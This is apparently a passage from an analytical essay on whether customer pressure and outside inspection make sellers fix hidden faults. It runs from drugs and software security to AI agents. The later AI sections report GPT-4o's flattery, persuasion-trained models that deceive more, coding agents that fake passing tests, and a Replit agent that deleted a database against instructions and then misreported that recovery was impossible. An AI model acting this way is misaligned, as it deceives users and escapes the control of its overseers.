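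Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman blamed the law for the drop. He then looked for evidence that the drugs had improved. If doctors before 1962 had been fooled into prescribing useless new drugs, they should have stopped with experience, and sales of new drugs should have held up better once the law screened out the useless ones. He found little sign of this and concluded that doctors had not been wasting much money on ineffective drugs. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he put the net cost of withheld drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death, and the cost of higher prices at another $50 million.

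His argument makes a strong point that applies to any outside tester. Regulators too may respond mainly to the harm that people can see. People who die because a good drug is late are as hard to identify as people who die from a bad one, and they don't know what they missed. A regulator that approves another thalidomide will face public fury, but one that delays a useful drug by three years may hear no complaints.

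An essay from the Cato Institute describes the reception of such calculations among policy experts as "exceedingly chilly". McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, challenged Peltzman's analysis in the journal that had published it. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though by less than in America. The 1962 law therefore probably caused only some of the American decline, which weakens part of Peltzman's case.

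A more basic difficulty is that Peltzman used doctors' prescriptions to judge whether drugs worked. That is reasonable for a sleeping pill, but much less so for a drug whose benefit or harm shows up only in a large trial. Vioxx would have passed his test in 2003, because doctors had four years' experience with it and were still prescribing it. The 1962 law also led to a review of drugs approved since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had had years to discover this. Peltzman's defenders can answer that many of these products may have sold poorly, in which case counting them would exaggerate the waste.

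| Hazard | Who traced it to the product | What removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned Tylenol | A nurse and other officials, within about a day | A recall and new packaging, under pressure from customers and the FDA |
| Heart risk of Vioxx | Researchers running Merck's trials | Merck's withdrawal, after a safety board stopped a trial |
| Weak Budeprion XL | Patients and doctors, then an FDA study | The FDA's finding that it was not equivalent |
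| Ranbaxy's false data | An employee | Import bans and prosecution |
| Ineffective drugs approved before 1962 | Expert panels | FDA orders |

Tylenol was the only case in which patients' choices were the main pressure against the harmful product, and even then officials had first told patients what to avoid. Budeprion XL patients noticed the problem themselves, but it took a study to show that the pill, and not their illness, was the cause. Vioxx patients who had heart attacks could not tell whether the drug had caused them, and the rest had a painkiller that worked, so neither group knew of a fault to complain about.

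## Software: whether public exposure makes sellers repair or hide

If public exposure makes sellers remove hidden hazards anywhere, it should do so in software. One person with a copy of a program can find a security flaw and prove it exists, whereas it can take thousands of patients to show that a drug causes heart attacks. Software makers can also repair products they have already sold, often within days.

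Ordinary users still can't judge security, because a secure program looks the same to them as an insecure one. Someone who has used a program for five years without noticing trouble may have chosen a secure one, been lucky, or missed an intruder copying files. Security is therefore close to a credence good. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson uses Akerlof's model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. He adds that people prefer the program everyone else uses, so a company gains more by being early than by being careful. He writes that in such a market it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

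Testing by the seller doesn't settle the matter either. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of them, so the attacker's bug is probably not among them. (Anderson puts the defender's share at 10%, but his own figures imply 1%, which makes his point stronger.)

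One objection is that sellers may know as little about security as buyers, whereas Akerlof's sellers know exactly what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. A seller who doesn't know about a flaw isn't deliberately hiding it, so an outsider's report is more useful than punishment.

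### Microsoft after the worms

In July 2001 a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It got in through a flaw in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. Microsoft had released a repair a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September.

The technology advisory firm Gartner then told companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to IIS immediately (The Register, 2001). Its analyst John Pescatore compared IIS to a Fiat, saying that anyone who buys one should be prepared for frequent repairs (eWeek, *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*).

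Few customers left for good. In a Netcraft survey quoted by Smith (2001), about 80,000 internet addresses had stopped running IIS by September, but only some 2,000 of them were running a competitor's server. Most of the other owners seemed to have taken their sites down or blocked outside access. In another month, Netcraft counted 131,417 sites that had left IIS, mostly for the free server Apache (LWN). But IIS recovered in November and December and finished the year with 30.75% of the market, according to Baseline (2002). Pescatore told Baseline that switching would have been too expensive for 90% of organisations, since rewriting one complex application could cost $200,000. Microsoft's three main rivals claimed many defectors but could name only one who would speak on the record.

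Microsoft changed anyway. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees to put resolving security issues ahead of adding features. His memo, printed in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), suggests he did so because he feared that people would not be willing to use .NET, a new family of products Microsoft was about to sell to businesses. Customers who couldn't afford to abandon their old Microsoft software could still refuse to buy more.

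The security expert Bruce Schneier (2002) couldn't tell whether the memo was a real change or marketing. Microsoft's response was too expensive to be only marketing. The company says more than 11,000 Windows engineers stopped all development for ten weeks to work on security. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process that grew out of this work. Engineers list the ways an attacker might reach each component, feed the program malformed input to see what breaks, and switch off features that most customers don't need. Before release, a central team reviews the product independently of its developers. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their model to recommend much the same arrangement, with separate jobs for work that is easy to measure and work that isn't.

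The early results looked good. Microsoft reported issuing 40 bulletins about serious flaws in Windows 2000 Server during its first 320 days on sale, compared with nine for Windows Server 2003. The new version of IIS needed one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that was switched off by default. Lipner and Howard, who worked at Microsoft, still thought it "premature" to draw firm conclusions. Customers also had reason to be cautious, because within months a major flaw emerged in Windows Server 2003 and most other versions of Windows (eWeek's *Windows Not Trustworthy* (2003)). By 2012, though, outside security experts agreed that Windows had become harder to break into, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing*.

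Visible attacks seem to have prompted more repairs than published warnings did. Netcraft (2001) found far fewer vulnerable IIS shopping sites after the Code Red worm, probably because the worm was so disruptive that site owners could no longer ignore security. A year earlier, Netcraft had publicised a flaw in rival systems based on Sun's Java software that let an attacker take over another customer's session and buy goods or transfer money in that person's name. No worm had exploited this flaw, and the same survey found that well over a thousand sites, some of them well known, had not fixed it.

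Microsoft's improvement didn't last everywhere. In 2023 Chinese government hackers read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's online service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, called the company's security culture "inadequate" and the intrusion preventable (Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024)). The board concluded that Microsoft had drifted from the principles of 2002. GeekWire adds that the company corrected a public statement about the cause only after six months and repeated questions from the board.

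The State Department had discovered the intrusion from detailed activity logs, which Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive plans. Customers on cheaper plans had less chance of noticing the same attack. About a week after disclosing the hack, Microsoft agreed to give the logs to more of them. Outsiders can't take apart a service that runs on Microsoft's machines the way they could take apart a copy of Windows on their own computers.

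### How much publication speeds up repairs

A maker who is told of a flaw privately may do nothing, but publishing it at once alerts attackers before a repair exists. The usual compromise is to tell the maker first and publish after a deadline. CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a policy of publishing after 45 days, whether or not there was a repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.

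Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to measure how long companies took to release repairs for security flaws. On any given day, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair if the flaw was public. If the daily chance were 1% while a flaw was secret, the average wait would be 100 days. Publication would raise the chance to about 2.5% and cut the average wait to about 40 days.

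Raw data can make public disclosure appear to slow repairs, because people tend to report the worst flaws privately and companies repair those first. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed data from an earlier version of this research and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unrepaired for longer. After adjusting for severity, it concluded that private disclosure made repairs 35% slower, later revised to 63%. But this conclusion seems to rest on a misreading of the model. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means a faster repair, and the average coefficient for private disclosure was positive. Unless the labels for the two groups were reversed, the figures contradict the conclusion. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the estimate of two and a half suggests.

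Deadlines seem to work for Project Zero. Companies took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) report in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that legislation may speed up repairs too.

Investors add some pressure. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, estimated that a software company's shares fell by about 0.6% when somebody announced a flaw in its product, and by more if no repair was ready. Unlike the penalty for a car recall, this larger fall gives the company a reason to repair the flaw before the news comes out.

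Competition has mixed effects. Several companies often use the same faulty code, and *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) found that the number of companies sharing a flaw affected how quickly each repaired it, even when they sold to different customers. A company that repairs late looks bad beside the others. But *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Arrah-Marie, 2024), a study of web browsers, found that browser makers released repairs faster when a few companies dominated the market. Browsers are free and funded by advertising, so customers can't reward a safer one by paying more.

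### What publication costs users

Publication also helps attackers. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured this by counting attempts to exploit 328 flaws on 14 "honeypots", computers that have no legitimate use, so anyone who contacts them is probably malicious. The counts cover nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003.

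On average, flaws with a published repair attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a repair. When a company repaired a flaw that nobody had publicised, attacks jumped, then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the repaired program with the old one to find the flaw, and many users take weeks to install the repair. But when the flaw was already public, the repair reduced attacks. These results come from honeypots, decoy machines that catch only attackers who try machines at random, so they don't cover a spy who saves a secret flaw for one valuable target.

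*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws that their finders published in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more targets.

Whether publication prevents more attacks than it causes depends on how much sooner the repair arrives. Suppose a secret flaw attracts 10 attacks a day and takes 100 days to repair, which makes 1,000 attacks. If publication cuts the wait to 40 days, it reduces the total as long as there are fewer than 25 attacks a day until the repair. In an economic model that Arora, Telang and Xu published in 2004, setting the seller a deadline works better than either secrecy or instant publication, because the threat of publication may be enough to get the repair made.

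The calculation stops when the repair is released, but owners who haven't installed it are still in danger. Code Red did its damage to such owners a month after the release. Microsoft and others have since partly solved this problem by making many updates automatic, but carmakers still have it with unrepaired cars.

### Silent repairs and misleading counts

A company can also repair a flaw without telling anyone. In 2010 the firm Core Security analyzed two Microsoft updates and found three repairs that Microsoft's bulletins did not mention. Microsoft said it didn't need to list a flaw its own staff had found if the same update fixed it. A good argument for this is that announcing a flaw draws attackers to people who haven't updated. But customers who don't know that an update matters for security may put off installing it, and they will think the product had fewer flaws than it did.

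Keeping a repair quiet is worse if the repair doesn't work, because outsiders can check only the repairs they know about. Frank Li and Vern Paxson examined thousands of security repairs in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and reported in 2017 that about 7% did not completely remove the flaw.

This makes the number of published flaws a poor measure of quality. Microsoft's impressive figures for Windows Server 2003 counted bulletins, and one bulletin can cover many flaws. Baseline noted in early 2002 that the latest repair for IIS combined about a dozen fixes. Microsoft had also added a new severity rating since Windows 2000 came out, so it had to re-rate the old bulletins for the comparison. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) says that the company applied the same rules to both products, but Microsoft was still rating its own products.

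The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Microsoft now pays outsiders who report them, and it had published more than 7,600 over two decades, according to its *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). A company that threatened to sue these outsiders would publish fewer flaws and might look safer to a careless buyer. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a better measure, the price someone would have to pay an outsider to find a new flaw. Hiding flaws from customers doesn't raise that price unless it also hides them from attackers.

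### Tracking on phones

Companies profit from tracking their users, whereas most software flaws are mistakes they would rather not have made. Many phone apps send advertising firms reports of what their users do, and the firms combine reports from different apps into a profile of each person. Users don't notice this while they play a game or check the weather.

Apple tried to make tracking visible. From December 2020, developers had to state on an App Store label what data their apps collected. From April 2021, apps also had to ask permission before tracking a user. If the user refused, Apple withheld the advertising identifier, a number that let companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Many people refused, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, expected the change to cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

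*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from the British App Store from before and after these changes. Apple's block on the identifier worked as promised, but the apps contained about as many tracking components as before, between three and four each on average. Many still collected details such as the phone's model, language and settings, which companies can combine into a "fingerprint" that may identify a phone without the identifier.

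Nine apps went further and sent such details to a server run by Umeng, a subsidiary of Alibaba, which returned an identifier that was the same in every app on the phone. This broke Apple's rules, and Kollnig and colleagues reported it to Apple in November 2021. When they checked again the following February, some of the apps were still fetching the identifier. Others had added a layer of encryption that made their traffic harder to inspect, and it was unclear whether their tracking had stopped. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers added the encryption because of the report.

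The labels were also unreliable. About a fifth of the apps claimed to collect no data. Of these, 80% contained a tracking component, and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as the researchers opened them. Some developers may not have known what other companies' components did in their apps. But Apple relied on developers to describe their own apps, so a developer who feared that an honest label would put customers off could file a false one with little risk.

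Still, more than the signs changed. The economists Bian, Pagel, Raval and Tang studied complaints of financial fraud in the United States. After Apple introduced its prompt, complaints fell in areas where more people used iPhones, by about 3% for every 10% increase in Apple's share of users. If they are right, the change reduced a harm that hardly any victim could have traced to an app. Apple did this by cutting off the identifier for everyone who refused, a restriction on apps that doesn't depend on users detecting anything.

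The company setting the restriction has interests of its own. Apple's rules covered tracking across different companies' apps and websites, so Apple could still use what it learned from its own services. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it had applied the prompt. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy, but objected that other companies' apps had to ask users for consent more than once and that this hurt small publishers most. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million on similar grounds that December.

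### Uber and the price of admitting a breach

In autumn 2016, two hackers copied data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers, and demanded money. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, learned of this ten days after he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission about an earlier breach. To hide the new breach, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its "bug bounty" programme, which rewards people who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

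American states required companies to tell people whose driver's licence numbers had been stolen, but telling them would have invited lawsuits, bad publicity and more questions from the Federal Trade Commission. Uber told nobody for a year. A new chief executive disclosed the breach in November 2017, and Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Customers punished Uber much less, and its bookings rose in the quarter when it disclosed the breach.

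Share prices suggest that concealment can look like a reasonable gamble. In 2018 the accounting researchers Amir, Levi and Livne compared cyberattacks that companies had disclosed with attacks they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by 3.6% in the month when a withheld one came to light. If those were the costs of the same attack, hiding it would pay whenever the chance of discovery was below

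0.7/3.6 = 19%.

The disclosed and hidden attacks probably weren't equally serious, because companies seem to withhold the worse ones. If admitting such an attack at once would have cost 2%, hiding it would pay whenever the chance of discovery was below 56%. So the larger loss after discovery does not prove that investors punish concealment very much, since some of that loss comes from the attack being worse.

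Customers react weakly to a single breach. In a RAND Corporation survey, only 11% of people who had received a breach notice said they had stopped dealing with the company. Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that hospitals lost patients when breaches accumulated over three years. Companies that lose customers' financial data can suffer more. The American retailer Target lost the details of 40 million payment cards just before Christmas 2013, and its profit for that quarter fell by 46%.

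Forcing companies to disclose data breaches does some good. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared American states before and after they passed notification laws, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6%. That could be because companies took more care or because people who received a notice watched their accounts. Since 2023, American listed companies have also had to tell investors about a serious cyberattack within four business days. But as with car defects, the deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is serious. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in deciding, but an outsider can't prove such a delay without finding out what the company knew.

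### Who can inspect, and who can leave

Zoom faced pressure much like Microsoft's and responded faster. It had advertised end-to-end encryption, which means that not even the company can listen to a call. In March 2020 the news site The Intercept reported that the claim was false, which users could not have detected by listening to their calls. Around the same time, researchers who had examined the program and its traffic published other flaws, and SpaceX and New York City's schools told their staff to stop using it. Zoom suspended work on new features for 90 days and introduced real end-to-end encryption that October.

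Most of Zoom's users didn't react like this. Its daily meeting participants grew from 200 million in March to 300 million in April, because the pandemic had kept people at home. The company risked losing large customers that employed security staff and could move thousands of users to a competitor at once. Microsoft's business customers would have found it harder to switch, but Microsoft wanted to sell them something new, and repeated worm attacks kept them aware of the problem.

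Equifax, a credit-reporting company, was under much less pressure from the people it harmed. In 2017 hackers stole its records on about 147 million people through a software flaw for which a fix had been available for two months. Most of the victims had never chosen Equifax, which gets data about them from banks and other lenders, and they couldn't move their records elsewhere. The lenders could have switched to another company, but the stolen personal data wasn't theirs, and Equifax's revenue rose slightly the following year. Most of the pressure came from regulators and lawsuits, including a settlement of up to $700 million in 2019.

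Outside inspection is the hardest of these conditions to replace. Large customers can threaten to leave only after somebody has shown them a fault, and repeated exposure requires people who keep looking. Kollnig and colleagues could watch what phone apps sent, but outsiders could see less once developers encrypted the messages or moved the tracking to their own servers. An AI agent that runs on its maker's servers resembles Microsoft's online email more than a copy of Windows. Outsiders can examine what it does to their own files, but they usually need the company's permission to see the rest.

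## Whether the people who use AI agents want less autonomy

Customers who can see a fault and easily leave will push a seller to fix it only if the fault bothers them. Most of the drivers and patients in earlier examples would have avoided the hazard had they known about it, although some buyers of Volkswagen's diesels might not have. It is less clear that users of AI agents mind when an agent oversteps, because the overstep can finish the job sooner and any harm may fall on somebody else.

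### Garages that pass dirty cars

Emissions tests in New York State provide some of the best evidence that buyers can reward misconduct. Licensed private garages run the tests, and the state fixes the price, which from 2007 to 2010 was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore couldn't attract drivers by charging less, and most drivers want their cars to pass.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from those years. For each garage, they counted the other garages within 0.2 miles. They compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra nearby garage raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each one turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first nearby garage seems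 to have had about three times the average effect.

Garages had a good reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and those who left took their repair work elsewhere. Servicing and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost about $2,200 a year, and about half of such a bill is typically gross profit.

Cars in areas with many garages might also have been in better condition, in ways that age and mileage don't capture. Bennett and colleagues could check this because of a change in the testing rules. A mechanic can get a faulty car through by erasing the fault codes in its computer just before the test. This also resets several indicators, which stay unset until the car has been driven far enough to repeat its self-checks. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars up to the 2000 model year but only one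 on later cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. Each extra neighbouring garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. If better condition explained the higher pass rate, the newer cars should have passed more often too.

Other comparisons suggest that garages were trying to keep customers. The 442 garages in the sample that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not pass more cars when more garages were nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, 40% of which stopped testing within a year, responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where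 to open, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these results.

Drivers reward lenient garages because the pollution harms mostly other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a repair costs the driver $400 and the cleaner air is worth $2,000, spread over a million people. The repair is worthwhile overall, but the driver's own share of the benefit is a fifth of a cent. A driver who knows this still saves $400 by finding a garage that will pass the car without the repair. Better information could make the problem worse, because a public list of pass rates would help drivers find the most lenient garages.

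Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years. They compare the resulting pollution to that of another million cars, but they assume that every car wrongly passed was among the dirtiest 1% on the road. New York audited every garage in 2010 and, partly as a result, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year. The effect of competition might have been larger without these audits.

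### Flattery and the ratings for GPT-4o

AI companies also learn what their customers like, and sometimes train their models on those preferences. The best-documented example concerns flattery, and it shows what can happen when a company relies on users' approval. Flattery isn't unwanted autonomy, though, since a chatbot that praises a bad idea hasn't exceeded its permissions.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

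Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The results of the company's usual tests also looked good, although none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

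Feedback from users also helped OpenAI spot the problem within two days, which supports the view that customers notice and punish bad behaviour. But this flattery was blatant, and people soon shared absurd examples online. A model that agreed with users only slightly too often might have kept good ratings and drawn no complaints.

Users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, one user wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that the old model had helped them through anxiety and depression (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days, after complaints and cancelled subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). The company retired it in February 2026 despite another backlash, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes partly to the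 colder personality of its replacement.

By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That may understate its appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. OpenAI also wrote that feedback about the model's style and warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so market demand preserved some of what people liked about GPT-4o after the model was gone. But these users weren't asking for the April update, and a warm model can still tell people they are wrong.

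*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment that separates flattery from warmth more clearly. People who received flattering responses trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again, across different kinds of people and situations. Among participants who discussed a real conflict in their own lives, those who talked to a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship. This also harms the other person in the conflict, who has no say in which chatbot the user chooses.

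In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that people tire of. But if people return more often to a model that flatters them, a company that measures satisfaction by return visits may reward flattery again.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied AI models that businesses and campaigns might use to persuade other people. They trained the models to compete for the approval of simulated customers, voters and social media users, then measured how else the models changed.

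| Audience | What the models gained | What increased along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Voters | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media users | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The deception increased even when the researchers told the models to be truthful. Training had reinforced whatever won over the audience, including false claims the audience couldn't check.

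These are relative increases, so they don't show how common deception became. If 10 of every 100 advertisements were deceptive at first, a 14% rise would mean only one or two more. Real customers may also be harder to fool than simulated ones, and they can return a product that doesn't match its description. Still, a seller who uses such a model has little reason to complain, since sales have gone up and the deception harms the customers instead.

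### Complaints about faked tests

Users do punish some kinds of cheating. In early 2025 programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made a failing test pass without fixing the program, for example by writing the expected answer directly into the code. Anthropic had described this behavior when it released the model. In May 2025 it advertised its Claude 4 models as 65% less likely to take shortcuts on tasks especially prone to them. That August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version gave deceptive answers in 2.1% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, compared with 4.8% for an earlier model, o3.

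Companies probably wouldn't advertise such figures if they thought customers didn't care, so this is good evidence that buyers select for obedient AI. But each company measured its own models, and training a model not to cheat can also teach it to cheat less obviously.

The complaints came largely from people who could read the code. A programmer who opens the file can see that the agent hard-coded the answer, but someone who builds software by describing it in plain language may see only that the program seems to work. While Jason Lemkin was building his application on Replit, the agent created a fake algorithm that made the system appear to work, according to Gizmodo. As more people without programming skills use coding agents, a smaller share of customers will be able to detect this kind of cheating.

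### What the deleted database cost Replit

The deletion of Lemkin's database was much easier to notice. According to SaaStr, the community for software founders that Lemkin runs, the agent wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies after he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he wrote he would "never trust @Replit again". Replit's chief executive promised him a refund. Lemkin then recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

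Replit announced its main changes within 72 hours. According to Replit's documentation, its agent can no longer modify the live database. But when the user publishes a new version of an application, any changes to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, also apply to the live one. An agent's mistake could therefore still destroy live data if the user publishes without noticing it.

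After Replit's changes, SaaStr wrote that the new planning mode still didn't seem to truly enforce a code freeze, and that other platforms had the same weakness.

The incident had no obvious effect on sales. The table shows Replit's annualised revenue, which is roughly what it would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $100 million | Company figure |
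| July 2025, month of the deletion | $106 million | Outside estimate |
| September 2025 | $150 million | Company figure |
| October 2025 | $253 million | Outside estimate |
| December 2025 | $300 million | Outside estimate |
| April 2026 | $525 million | Outside estimate |

The company figures come from TechCrunch's *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue*, and the estimates from two articles by Asplund, *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* and *Replit passes $500M/year* (2026). Revenue might have grown faster without the deletion, and the jump between September and October may partly reflect different ways of counting. Investors weren't discouraged either, valuing Replit at $3 billion in September 2025 and $9 billion the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026).

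Less than two months after the deletion, Replit launched a new agent, which it advertised as "ten times more autonomous than previous versions" (Replit, 2025). It said the agent could work for up to 200 minutes at a time, compared with 20 for the previous one. Replit evidently believed that its customers wanted an agent that needed less supervision.

Lemkin seems to have wanted one too. He later told Replit's staff that he had built more than ten applications this way, which people had used over 750,000 times, and on SaaStr he called himself "a mass convert". This was reasonable if the agent saved him months of work and the changes had removed the worst risk. Replit had responded to a public complaint from a well-known investor, not to a loss of customers, so someone with fewer followers might have waited longer for a fix.

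### The demand for agents that ask less often

Other companies also sell agents that work with little supervision, such as Cognition's Devin, which takes on whole programming jobs. By September 2026, Cognition's revenue was approaching $900 million a year and investors valued the company at $48 billion, according to Riley (2026), *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*.

Consumers are also giving agents access to their personal accounts. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for the company's personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half, the broadcaster CNA reported. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to customers who pay $20 a month, according to Fortune. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects,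 without waiting for a request each time. But people who set up an account may not keep using the agent, and it is too early to tell how many Dots users will.

These figures measure demand for delegated autonomy. Someone who lets an agent do the shopping hasn't agreed to pay $31 for eggs. But an agent that has access to more accounts and works longer between checks has more opportunities to overstep without its user noticing.

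Many agents ask permission before they do something risky, but users seldom refuse. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code approved 93% of its requests. In a separate analysis that year, it found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. But participants in Yan's simulated workday also approved many actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

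Approving every request without checking it can be sensible. Suppose an agent asks permission 50 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to check. Checking them all takes about eight minutes, which costs $8 if the user's time is worth $60 an hour. If one request in 1,000 would cause $100 of damage, checking prevents an average of $5 of damage a day, so the user loses less by clicking "allow" every time. This calculation leaves out damage to other people and assumes that a user who checks a request can tell whether it is harmful.

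Experienced users still pay attention to what the agent does. In Anthropic's analysis, they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This approach works only when an overstep is easy to notice and undo.

Businesses also accept hidden risks for a good price. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had criticised American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, for using Chinese AI models with downloadable weights, which the chairs regard as a security risk. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. This is only indirect evidence about autonomy, since the chairs were warning about security in general and not about models exceeding their permissions. A company that runs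 a model on its own computers may also be able to monitor and restrict it more closely than a model it rents.

### Who bears the harm

What buyers do about an overstep depends on who it harms and whether they notice. Suppose an overstep saves the user *b* dollars but does *h* dollars of harm to the user and *e* dollars of harm to other people. The user notices the harm and traces it to the agent with probability *p*. A user who judges agents by experience and cares only about personal costs will prefer the agent that oversteps if

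*b* > *ph*.

The overstep does more harm than good overall if *h* + *e* > *b*. The harm to other people, *e*, matters in this second condition but doesn't affect the user's choice. The table gives an invented example of each kind of harm. In each example, the overstep saves the user $20 and does $100 of harm.

| Who the overstep harms | Example | Chance that the user notices and traces the harm | Harm the user takes into account | User's choice |
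|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, visibly | Deleting files to make room for a new program | 90% | $90 | Drop the agent |
| The user, invisibly | Giving a shop extra personal data to get a discount | 5% | $5 | Keep the agent |
| Other people | Reserving five restaurant tables when the user asked for one, then cancelling four late | Any | $0 | Keep the agent |

Market pressure works best on the first kind of harm. Replit's changes and the complaints about faked tests suggest that companies respond quickly when customers can see the damage. Even then, a company may limit the damage without making the agent more obedient, and customers may stay because the agent is useful.

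Outside testing can change whether users keep an agent that harms them in ways they don't notice. In this example, the user would drop the agent once the chance of noticing the harm and tracing it to the agent rose above 20%. A published test result could have the same effect if customers understood it and another agent did better. Flattery is harder to deal with because people enjoy it and may keep choosing a flattering model even after learning that its advice is worse.

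Testing alone doesn't solve the third problem. A customer who learns that an agent reserves several tables at once may choose it for that reason, just as a driver might look for the garage with the highest pass rate. Some customers would object on principle, but restaurants can't rely on this. Restaurants can demand deposits or block the agent, or the law can make the customer or the developer pay for the empty tables.

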